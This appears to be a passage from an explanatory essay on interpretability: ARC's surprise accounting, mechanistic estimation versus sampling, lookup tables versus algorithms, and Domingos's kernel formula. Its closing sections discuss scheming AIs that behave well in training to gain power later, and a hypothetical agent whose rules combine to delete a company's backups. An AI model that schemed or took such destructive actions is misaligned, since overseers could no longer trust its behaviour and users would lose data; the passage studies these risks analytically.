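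ARC also produced a heuristic argument for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It follows roughly the same reasoning as the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy, but it estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy. Unlike the proof, the heuristic argument guarantees nothing, and it can be badly wrong if it misses important structure in the network.

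### Surprise accounting

Without a guaranteed bound, ARC needs another way to grade explanations. It asks how surprising a fact about a network still is once we have the explanation, and adds the surprise in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of explanation + surprise given explanation.

Both are measured in bits and calculated from probabilities in the same way as loss. ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for every combination of inputs.

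With no explanation, true and false are equally likely outputs for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so each output carries 1 bit of surprise. The total surprise is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or 256 bits.

Next, we notice that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate is true for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so true outputs are now less surprising:

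1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching positions where a NOT gate could go. At the 8 pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate, and at the other 7, either both halves have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, which brings the total to 16. Matching signals in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites. But we haven't yet looked at which gates are AND and which are OR, so we have to treat those as random, and the expected correlation between the halves shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate.

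An OR gate is false only when both its inputs are false. That would happen a quarter of the time if the halves were unrelated, but the negative correlation lowers it to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.219. The chance of a true output is therefore about 0.781, and the total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

After 15 bits of explanation, we have saved less than a tenth of a bit overall. But then we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the other way round. There are 7 such pairs, which cost 7 more bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, they make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half. One of the two must always be true, so the output of the OR gate is always true and no surprise is left:

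23 + 0 = 23 bits.

ARC knows there is nothing more to find because the circuit was built by choosing the top half at random and copying its opposite. The example also shows why explanations can be hard to find, since the pattern of NOT gates looks almost worthless until someone finds the pattern of AND and OR gates.

### The bits in addition modulo 113

The same accounting can compare a lookup table with the trigonometric procedure for addition modulo 113. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities and so carries log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, which gives

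12,769 × 6.82 ≈ 87,000 bits.

A network that gets every pair right presents 87,000 bits of surprise if we have no explanation. A full lookup table removes all of that surprise, but the table itself contains 87,000 bits, so the total is unchanged. A table of only the training pairs, about 30% of all pairs, takes 26,000 bits and leaves 61,000 bits of surprise on the held-out pairs, which again makes 87,000. Each row adds as many bits to the table as it removes from the surprise. To do better, we have to use some structure. For example, *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, so only 6,441 rows are needed, and the total falls to about 44,000 bits.

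The trigonometric procedure takes far fewer bits to describe. We have to state the formulas, the number 113 and the frequency of each circle. If the formulas fit into a program of 200 characters, at eight bits each, they take 1,600 bits. There are 56 usefully different frequencies, so each circle adds about 5.8 bits, and five circles add about 29. The total is under 1,700 bits, about 2% of the full table.

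However, this only describes a procedure. An even shorter program could add the two numbers and take the remainder, and it would give the same 12,769 answers without any circles. To explain why a particular network gets them right, we also have to show that its weights carry out the procedure. Suppose the network has to place each number within the correct sixteenth of each of five circles. A random position would be right one time in 16, which makes 4 bits of surprise per position:

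113 × 5 × 4 = 2,260 bits.

The weights that score the 113 possible answers might add about as much again, and the weights in between would add more. These figures are illustrative, but they show that most of the total comes from connecting the procedure to the network. The two explanations also scale differently, since doubling 113 would double the number of positions but quadruple the number of rows in the table.

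Sometimes a lookup table is the best explanation. The 50,000 random image labels that Zhang and colleagues used contain about 166,000 bits, and because they are random, almost certainly no explanation of a network that gets them all right is shorter than a table of the labels. Under ARC's rule, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

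Surprise accounting doesn't specify how accurate an estimate of the loss must be or how much computation it may use. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set a standard for both by comparison with random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's loss. People run the network on *N* random inputs and average the losses, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the loss divided by *N*. If the loss has a standard deviation of 2 bits across inputs, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02 bits.

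ARC conjectures that one can always do at least as well by reasoning from the weights. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation and a computing budget equivalent to *N* runs. For every possible setting of the weights, there should be an explanation that meets these conditions, whatever the budget:

- The explanation is at most about as large as the network itself.
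- The estimator takes no longer than about *N* runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with *N* runs.
- The estimate is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of the last condition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal overview by an ARC researcher, explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose an explanation implies that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator may only answer 100/2ⁿ, because it can't use those 100 results to change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. To answer 1, it needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

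To prevent the explanation from simply stating the average output, ARC splits the input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value for one part, the context, and has to estimate the average output over the other. A 100-bit context has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, each with its own average. No explanation could list that many, so a lookup table of final answers is ruled out.

An explanation can still include smaller tables. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs depends only on the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. There is no further reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to check all 1,024 cases. With a budget of only 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC asks only that estimators match sampling in general. ARC expects them to do far better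 on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

ARC doesn't require that people understand the explanation, whereas *The Heuristics Hypothesis* uses human understanding to decide which rules count. An ARC explanation could be as large and obscure as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. This makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also means that finding such an explanation might not let anyone say whether the network uses heuristics or an algorithm.

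Someone also has to find the explanation, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation in parallel, taking about as long as the training itself.

The input distribution is a further difficulty. ARC's mathematical problems use inputs such as random bits, but no formula gives the probability that the next user of a chatbot will ask for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that we can learn this only by observing users, and proposes estimating the input distribution from samples while analysing the network itself mechanistically. The overview reports that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

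### Results on random networks

ARC has tested the idea mainly on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The networks had no attention heads, and every neuron in one layer connected to every neuron in the next.

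The method calculates how the distribution of inputs changes in each layer, without running the network on any input. In the first layer, each neuron adds up normally distributed numbers, so the sum is normally distributed too. The neuron then replaces negative values with zero. If the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The outputs are no longer normally distributed, so the next layer is harder. The method keeps track of the averages, of how pairs of neurons vary together, and of higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more of them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the layers are wide enough.

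The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise it for real hardware.

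The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the typical error was less than 30%. Sampling 5,695 runs would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero. This result matters more for understanding behaviour in rare situations than for explaining test loss.

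But a network with random weights hasn't stored any data or learned any heuristics or algorithm, and ARC's estimator works without an explanation in this case. The results show that reasoning from the weights can sometimes beat sampling, but they don't test whether an explanation of the right size exists for a trained network. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights.

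The current method is likely to fail on trained networks because it drops most high-order statistics, and training can make particular ones important. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. In 2026 it launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better methods for random networks with eight hidden layers. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that designing good methods for trained networks is difficult "even for tiny models".

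ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression of the weights, but *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network does. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

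## Why is it hard to separate the stored data from the network that reads it?

In a trained network, the same weights store whatever is kept of the training data and carry out the calculation that turns it into an answer. A zip file, by contrast, is separate from the program that opens it. The program works on any zip file and contains none of the file's text, so the data is clearly in the file.

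Calling a network a lookup table implies that its weights store examples and that the process that reads them is simple enough to count as looking up. The difficulty begins with the second claim.

### A table with an unrestricted reader

We can write any lookup system as two steps. A reader *R* turns the input *x* into a key, and a table *T* holds an answer for each key:

answer = *T*(*R*(*x*)).

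If *R* can be any function, every function has this form. A chess program counts as a lookup table if *R* works out the best move and *T* maps each move to itself. When *R* outputs "knight to f3", *T* returns "knight to f3". The program also counts as a lookup table if *R* passes the position on unchanged and *T* lists the best move for every possible position. Both descriptions match the program's outputs, so calling it a lookup table gives no information about how it works.

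If we fix the reader in advance, the lookup-table description becomes a real claim, but it may be false. For example, image classifiers don't work by finding the training image with the most similar pixels and copying its label. Khandelwal and colleagues' language model also had a fixed reader, but that reader relied on representations from a trained network.

Counting bits helps a little. If we count the reader's bits as well as the table's, as ARC's surprise accounting would, then a reader that contains a chess engine adds many bits to the total. But the total doesn't depend on how we divide it between the two. A 10,000-bit explanation is the same length whether we assign 9,000 bits to the table and 1,000 to the reader or the other way round. A low total is therefore a sign that the explanation is good, but not that the network is a lookup table.

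### Nearest neighbours in addition modulo 113

The small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 is a good test case because we know what it does. Each number it receives is encoded as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so the encoding places 70 no closer to 71 than to 3. The natural measure of similarity between two input pairs is therefore the number of positions in which they match.

Take the held-out pair 70 + 60, whose answer is 17. There are 224 other pairs that share a number with it: 112 start with 70 and 112 end with 60. About 67 of them are in the training data, and all of them have the wrong answer, because changing just one of the two numbers always changes the sum. For example, 70 + 61 gives 18 and 3 + 60 gives 63. A vote among the nearest neighbours can therefore produce any answer except the right one, which is worse than guessing. Pairs with no number in common are all equally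 far away, and they include every answer about equally often. (If the measure ignores order, 60 + 70 counts as identical to 70 + 60, which rescues the roughly 30% of cases where the swapped pair is in the training data.)

If each pair is instead represented by the angle of its sum on a circle with 113 positions, 70 + 60 lands on the same position as 112 other pairs, including 71 + 59, 0 + 17 and 112 + 18. About 34 of those 112 are in the training data, so copying the nearest stored answer works for almost every held-out pair. But placing a pair at the right angle requires adding its two numbers. The stored examples are then needed only to match each of the 113 positions to a number.

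There is also a halfway case. Suppose the representation places each of the two numbers on its own circle but doesn't combine them. The four pairs closest to 70 + 60 are then 69 + 60, 71 + 60, 70 + 59 and 70 + 61. Their answers are 16, 18, 16 and 18, which average to 17. Here the representation only has to put the numbers in order, and interpolation does the rest. (On average only about one of the four would be in the training data, so a working system would need a cleverer way to average.)

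We can therefore credit more or less of this network's success on held-out pairs to interpolation, depending on which layer we start from. We could fairly call it a nearest-neighbour system if we looked only at the final step, after the network has combined the angles, but a nearest-neighbour system working on the raw inputs would get nearly every held-out pair wrong.

### Domingos's formula

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos found a similarity measure that nobody has to choose by hand. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he argued that networks trained in the standard way are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. A kernel is a function that gives any two inputs a similarity score, and a kernel machine has the form

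*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th training input, *K* is the kernel, and *b* and the coefficients *a*ᵢ are fixed numbers. Each stored example raises or lowers the output, and it has a larger effect the more similar it is to *x*.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, go through the proof step by step. It needs only the chain rule from calculus. Suppose the network outputs a single number *f*(*x*), and its loss is half the squared error, added up over the training examples. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the steps are infinitely small, each weight *w*ⱼ changes at the rate

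d*w*ⱼ/d*t* = Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)) × ∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*w*ⱼ.

The bracket is the current error on example *i*, whose correct answer is *y*ᵢ. The derivative is the effect of this weight on the output for that example. As the weights change, so does the output on a new input *x*:

d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = Σⱼ ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ⱼ × d*w*ⱼ/d*t*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)) × *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

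where *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ⱼ × ∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*w*ⱼ.

Two inputs count as similar at time *t* if the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, so that correcting one also shifts the other. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final output:

*f*_final(*x*) = *f*_start(*x*) + Σᵢ ∫ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)) *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) d*t*.

This holds for any input, even one unlike the training data. Real training takes finite steps, and Courtois and colleagues show that this adds an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that varying the learning rate during training only adds a factor inside the integral.

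A sum of similarities isn't necessarily a blend of stored answers, so the formula doesn't prove that networks interpolate between stored examples. For example, a model with one weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, starts at *w* = 0 and trains on a single example, *x* = 2 with answer 6. Training ends at *w* = 3. The similarity between any *x* and the stored example is 2*x*, and the error on the example, added up over training, is 1.5. For a new input of 5, the formula gives 10 × 1.5 = 15, which matches the trained model's output of 3 × 5. A system that blended stored answers could only answer 6. By this measure, 5 is also more similar to 2 (a score of 10) than 2 is to itself (a score of 4).

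### A similarity measure that contains the network

Unlike in the one-weight model, the similarity of two inputs can change during training in a network with learned representations. For example, a network might encode each word as two numbers and output a weighted sum of them, using the same two output weights for every word. Two different words share only those output weights, so their similarity is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second. If "cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), their similarity is 0, and correcting the output for "cat" doesn't change the output for "dog". If training then moves both words to (1, 1), their similarity becomes 2.

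We therefore need the weights at every moment of training to compute Domingos's formula. The formula doesn't separate the stored data from the network that reads it, because the network appears inside every similarity score.

Courtois and colleagues point out that in networks whose last layer takes a weighted sum, as most do, the derivatives that define the similarity include the inputs to that layer. Applying the same weighted sum to those inputs gives the network's output. If the network separates two classes perfectly, so do the derivatives. As with the angle of the sum, the representation used for the comparison already contains the answer.

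Researchers also dispute whether Domingos's result describes a kernel machine. To get the standard form, he has to split each integral into a total similarity and a coefficient. The coefficient is the average error on example *i*, with more weight on the moments when *x* and *x*ᵢ were similar. Those moments differ between new inputs, so the coefficient depends on *x*, which Courtois and colleagues call "difficult to interpret". *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) defines a kernel machine as having coefficients that don't depend on *x*, and Domingos's formula doesn't meet that definition.

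Other researchers have repaired the formula, but each repair has a drawback. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) gets constant coefficients by assuming that the error on each example keeps the same sign throughout training. Each coefficient is then +1 or −1, and the size of the error moves into the similarity score. Because the score now depends on how wrong the network was about the stored example at each stage of training, swapping the two inputs can change it. A kernel, as usually defined, has to be symmetric. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* proves an exact result for classifiers trained with ordinary finite steps, but its feature map treats training examples differently from new inputs.

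The bigger problem for the lookup-table account is that the formula holds for networks that generalise in very different ways. Courtois and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that networks interpolate near their training data and should not be expected to do well far from it. In an experiment that fits this interpretation, they trained a network to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple algorithm can do this by moving along each row of pixels and tracking whether it has crossed an odd or even number of outline pixels. The network reached almost 100% accuracy, but on a more complicated shape than those in training, the overlap between its answer and the right one was only 51% of their combined area.

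They then tried a one-dimensional version, using rows of 128 positions with ten marks each. For each position, the network had to determine whether the number of marks so far was odd. It trained on 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible rows. One design, which the researchers had built around the algorithm, learned it correctly when its layers were wide enough. On rows with 20 marks, twice as many as in training, its error was about 10⁻⁷. When the researchers added more layers, it learned a worse method, with an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with ten marks and 10⁻² on rows with 20.

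Domingos's formula applies to both networks, subject to technical conditions on smoothness and the training procedure. Each network can be written as a sum over 10,000 stored rows, whether or not it found the algorithm, so the existence of such a sum can't be evidence that a network merely looks things up. The narrower designs found the algorithm only when the researchers started them very close to it, which suggests that a network may fail to learn an algorithm it can represent.

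### Weights, effective programs and functions

In the discussion under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, its author, Furman, proposes a better place to look for the difference by distinguishing the weights, the "effective program" they carry out, and the resulting function from inputs to outputs. His analogy is an FPGA, a chip made of a generic grid of logic components. An engineer loads a configuration that turns the grid into a particular circuit. Every configuration for a given chip has the same length, but one might use only a handful of components while another uses them all.

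Two networks of the same design likewise have the same number of weights, however simple or complicated their methods. If one memorised all 12,769 pairs in the modular addition task and the other used trigonometry, they would also compute the same function. They would differ only in the effective program, so arguments over whether a network is a lookup table must be about that program.

A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* doubted that the explanation needed programs as a step between networks and functions. The commenter argued that a network is already a program, and that a table and an algorithm with the same outputs do equally well on new inputs, so we may as well say that training finds simple functions. Furman answered that a function counts as simple if any short program computes it, but training has no access to that program. Training can only adjust the network's existing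 weights, and two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training.

For example, the model *f*(*x*) = *uvx* computes the same function with *u* = *v* = 1 as with *u* = 10 and *v* = 0.1. By Domingos's measure, the similarity between two inputs *x* and *x*′ is (*u*² + *v*²)*xx*′. The factor *u*² + *v*² is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same error initially changes the second model's output about 50 times as fast.

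To use the idea, we need a way to measure an effective program. Furman's suggestion starts from degeneracy, which means that some change to the weights leaves the outputs the same, at least to a first approximation. For example, if a neuron never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output, so the network behaves like a smaller one without that neuron.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, turns degeneracy into a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a network whose loss is as low as it gets in its neighbourhood, and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too. Leaving aside a slowly varying factor,

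volume ∝ ε^λ.

With two weights and an extra loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss therefore adds 1/2 to λ, a weight with no effect adds nothing, and a weight whose effect grows only with its fourth power adds 1/4. Each time we halve the extra loss we accept, we need λ more bits of precision to specify the weights.

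*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that a function with a low learning coefficient needn't be simple. Its example is a model with 15 weights that produces polynomials up to the fourth degree. The coefficients of the higher powers are made by multiplying more weights together, which creates more redundancy, and the post argues that the model is therefore biased towards complicated polynomials. If so, a memorised table won't necessarily have a higher learning coefficient than the trigonometric procedure, although one would expect it to because more weights have to take particular values.

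Someone replying under the post questioned that example, since many settings of the weights also give the zero function, which is the simplest of all. They granted that one can build a model in which the simpler function has the higher coefficient, but argued that the coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent in a given model, whereas the length of the shortest program is meant to measure complexity independently of any model.

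A measure that depends on the model is arguably the right kind for explaining how a particular network works. λ might suggest that a network uses fewer weights than it has, but because it is a single number, it can't show which weights hold data and which read it, or whether the network uses a small table or a small algorithm.

The theory's main results also concern an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, and actual training can behave differently. Furman's example is a pseudorandom function, which a short program can compute but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Someone could write that program into a large network's weights by hand, and the ideal learner would find it from examples. Ordinary training couldn't find it, because doing so in a feasible amount of time would break the cryptography that relies on such functions.

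### "Obama" after "Barack"

ARC's work on explaining networks tries to separate facts about the data from the computation inside the network, rather than dividing the weights into a part that stores data and a part that reads it. In 2025, a researcher who had recently left ARC after 15 months argued that nobody knew how to separate the facts from the computation.

The early language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". These words go together because of American politics, which we can't discover by studying the network's weights. When we explain the network's low loss, we therefore have to take this pairing as given. It is an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that the network had to learn from examples.

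But once we accept one such fact, it isn't clear where to stop. If a model behaves well in every test, we could call that an empirical regularity too and leave it unexplained. The explanation then wouldn't help us find out whether the model has some hidden reason to behave well in tests.

Explaining too much is also a problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects them. An explanation of its predictions has to mention both facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better. But if the search for explanations rewarded such connections, it could end up rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take arbitrarily more computation than training the model, and the search might run out of computation before it reached anything important.

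We seem to want an explanation that goes as deep as the model's own knowledge and no deeper. The former ARC researcher doubted that this idea makes sense for a network. He also didn't think it would help to explain only the model's thinking and leave out its knowledge of the world, because the two probably can't be cleanly separated. A model may also know why some fact about the world is true, in which case the explanation should include the reason. Tools add to the difficulty, because if a model solves problems by running Python code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter, which isn't in the weights.

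One argument for optimism is that training already solves a similar problem. A network doesn't have room to store separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on for every object, so it has to learn something more general. But it does memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Reducing the loss determines which facts it memorises and which it derives. A search for explanations might strike the same balance if it used a suitable measure of quality. However, the search would also have to explain hidden motives that don't affect the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either.

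### ARC's answer in 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments that its plans had become clearer and more ambitious. ARC had been willing to treat some results of pure computation as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then count as a brute fact too. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in purely computational settings. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the weights more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC accepts brute facts only where the inputs come from an unknown source, such as human writing.

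This removes one of the choices that worried the former researcher. The search no longer involves choosing which parts of the network to explain, because a single explanation covers the whole network and the estimator handles unimportant details that have no structure. But ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. It plans to learn whatever helps predict the loss, reasoning that the network learned its own facts the same way. For a model that uses a calculator, one such fact would be that the calculator gives correct results.

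ARC prefers the simplest facts among those that predict the loss equally well. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny share of the network's weights can represent it. The claim "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it in full means specifying the model. A simpler fact might be that the people who wrote the training data were mostly polite. That fact doesn't mention the model, so we would still have to derive the model's politeness from its weights.

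### A random function and a chess player

The proposal works well for a random function. Zhang and colleagues' networks, for example, memorised random labels for images. The list of labels is the fact about the data, and we still have to explain how the weights produce the right label for each image. "Lookup table" correctly describes how the network gets its low training loss, and the stored data is separate from the network that reads it, because a second network with completely different weights could have memorised the same list.

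A pseudorandom function is a harder case. Its answers have a short description, but neither we nor a network trained on them could find it. For that network, the list of answers is the best fact available, even though a simpler one exists. If someone had written the generating program into the weights by hand, the network would compute the same answers, and ARC would want to explain that computation. The right division between fact and computation therefore depends on what the network does as well as on the data. "Prefer simple facts" has to mean simple facts that one can find with about as much effort as training the network took.

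Suppose a network predicts the moves of strong chess players by searching a few turns ahead. We could predict its low loss from the fact that the players usually make the moves this network would choose, but to state that fact we have to write out the network. A much simpler fact is that the players rarely make a move that loses a piece within three turns. To explain the network's low loss from this fact, we have to show that the network also recognises and avoids such moves, which means explaining its search. In this case, preferring simple facts gives the result ARC wants, because the network's planning still has to be explained.

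But the players plan too. To predict their moves as accurately as the network does, our description of the data may have to include how far they look ahead, how they value a position and what they tend to overlook. The description would then be a planner itself, perhaps as complicated as the network. We could explain the network's low loss by saying that two similar planners usually agree, without explaining how either works. Just as an unrestricted reader *R* could do all the computation credited to the table, the description of the data can contain all the planning that the explanation was meant to account for.

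A preference for simplicity limits this but doesn't obviously prevent it, since the simplest accurate description of what planners do may well include planning. The same goes for most human writing, because writers have aims and anticipate their readers. ARC intends to represent facts about the data in the same flexible form that machine learning uses, so the description could be another trained network. Someone would then have to explain that network too, and it would also have learned from real data. Participants in the 2025 discussion had already made this point about using a generative model to define the inputs.

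The returning researcher was fairly confident that ARC could find a smaller description of the data for any model that does interesting work internally, such as planning or inference. ARC hasn't tested this. The researcher thought ARC could test it fairly quickly, but only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, where there are no facts about the outside world to learn.

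## What can go wrong when heuristics combine?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming and others call deceptive alignment. He put the probability at 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. Whether networks are bags of heuristics seems to matter here, because it isn't obvious how a bag of heuristics could scheme.

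People disagree about what the heuristics picture implies for risk. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that a network made of heuristics has no underlying goal and so gives little reason to expect scheming. Another view is that heuristics can combine in untested ways and do harm without any goal. The closest published forecast is in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which expects failures that look like industrial accidents but doesn't attribute them to heuristics. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* supports a third view, that calling a network a collection of heuristics doesn't settle whether to expect scheming or harm without a goal, since a collection of simple rules can carry out a plan.

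### Why heuristics might make scheming unlikely

Belrose and Pope are responding to Carlsmith's argument that many different goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well. Carlsmith concludes that there are "more" possible schemers, so training should tend to produce one, other things being equal.

They reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions get most other sums wrong. From this count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums. But networks trained on this task do generalise, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

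This is a good objection to counting, but weaker evidence about scheming itself. We can see that training avoided networks that fail on new sums, because those networks have a high test loss. We can't rule out a schemer the same way, because it behaves well whenever it might be under test, so its test loss would be low.

Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. In their view, it "simply learns a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not find it useful to describe as a goal. This is close to shard theory, a research programme in which Pope is a leading figure. It holds that rewards during training shape many separate tendencies, called shards, which become active in different contexts, much as experience shapes a person's values. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization"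 with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Scheming would be difficult for a system of the second kind, because the same aim would have to guide it both while it behaved well in training and much later, when it stopped behaving well.

The essay gives two further reasons. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. Both reasons have exceptions. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a much longer chain than its layers alone allow, and the network that learned addition modulo 113 gives a different answer whenever one of its two input numbers changes.

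Belrose and Pope argue mainly against the idea that an AI would have a secret goal unlike anything in its training data. They don't claim that AIs will never act as if they had goals. If the data shows people pursuing goals, a model that imitates it well will behave similarly. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns would determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations or in agents that run for a long time.

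### Two rules that never met

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files. When the disk is nearly full, one rule in its network adds 2 to the score for deleting the backups. Another rule adds 2 when a user asks for a thorough clean-up. The agent deletes the backups if the score reaches 3. In training, nobody asked for a clean-up while the disk was nearly full, so the score never rose above 2 and the agent never deleted a backup. The first time both things happen together, the score reaches 4 and the agent deletes the backups.

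Neither rule had ever caused an error, so training had nothing to correct. Testing the rules one at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Deleting the backups also didn't serve any purpose the agent had.

Real networks output probabilities instead of applying a sharp threshold, so even one active rule slightly raises the training loss. Suppose the odds of deletion are normally 1 to 100 million, and each rule multiplies them by 10,000. With one rule active, the odds are 1 to 10,000. With both active, they are even. When deletion is the wrong action, giving it a probability of about 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.00014 bits to the loss, so training puts very little pressure on the network to weaken a rule that is useful for other decisions.

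How many such combinations are there? Take a network with 1,000 rules, each of which fires independently on one input in 1,000. The rules form 499,500 pairs and

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 ≈ 166 million triples.

On average, one rule fires per input. The chance that none fires is 36.8%, that exactly one fires is also 36.8%, that exactly two fire is 18.4%, and that three or more fire is about 8%.

Any particular pair fires together on one input in a million, so a million random tests would include about 63% of the pairs. They would probably catch the agent that deletes backups. But any given triple fires together on only one input in a billion, so a million tests would include at most about 0.1% of the triples. Suppose three rules each add 2 to the score and the agent acts at 5. Any two rules give 4, which is safe, but all three give 6, so the agent acts. A million tests would miss this failure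 99.9% of the time.

More data helps, but most larger combinations of rules would still be missing from it. A billion inputs would include 63% of the triples but only about 0.1% of the 41 billion groups of four. Four or more rules fire together on about 2% of inputs.

### Most new combinations must be harmless

After a million tests, about 8% of new inputs contain a triple that no test included. If new triples usually caused serious errors, the network would fail on nearly 8% of its inputs, and users would notice at once. Networks mostly work on such inputs, so nearly all new combinations must be harmless.

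Training probably explains much of this. Over a billion training inputs, each rule fires about a million times, alongside different combinations of other rules. A rule that helped only alongside certain others would often hurt performance, and training would weaken it. The rules that remain tend to be useful whichever other rules are active, which is also why a bag of heuristics can generalise.

So a new combination is poor evidence of danger by itself, which matters for any method of detecting new combinations. But many combinations can still be harmful. If one triple in a million is harmful, the network has about 166 harmful triples. Together they occur on one input in 6 million, so a million tests would have an 85% chance of missing them all. In a system that handled a billion inputs a day, they would occur about 166 times daily. Even a million tests without a failure would only show,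 with 95% confidence, that there are fewer than about 3,000 harmful triples.

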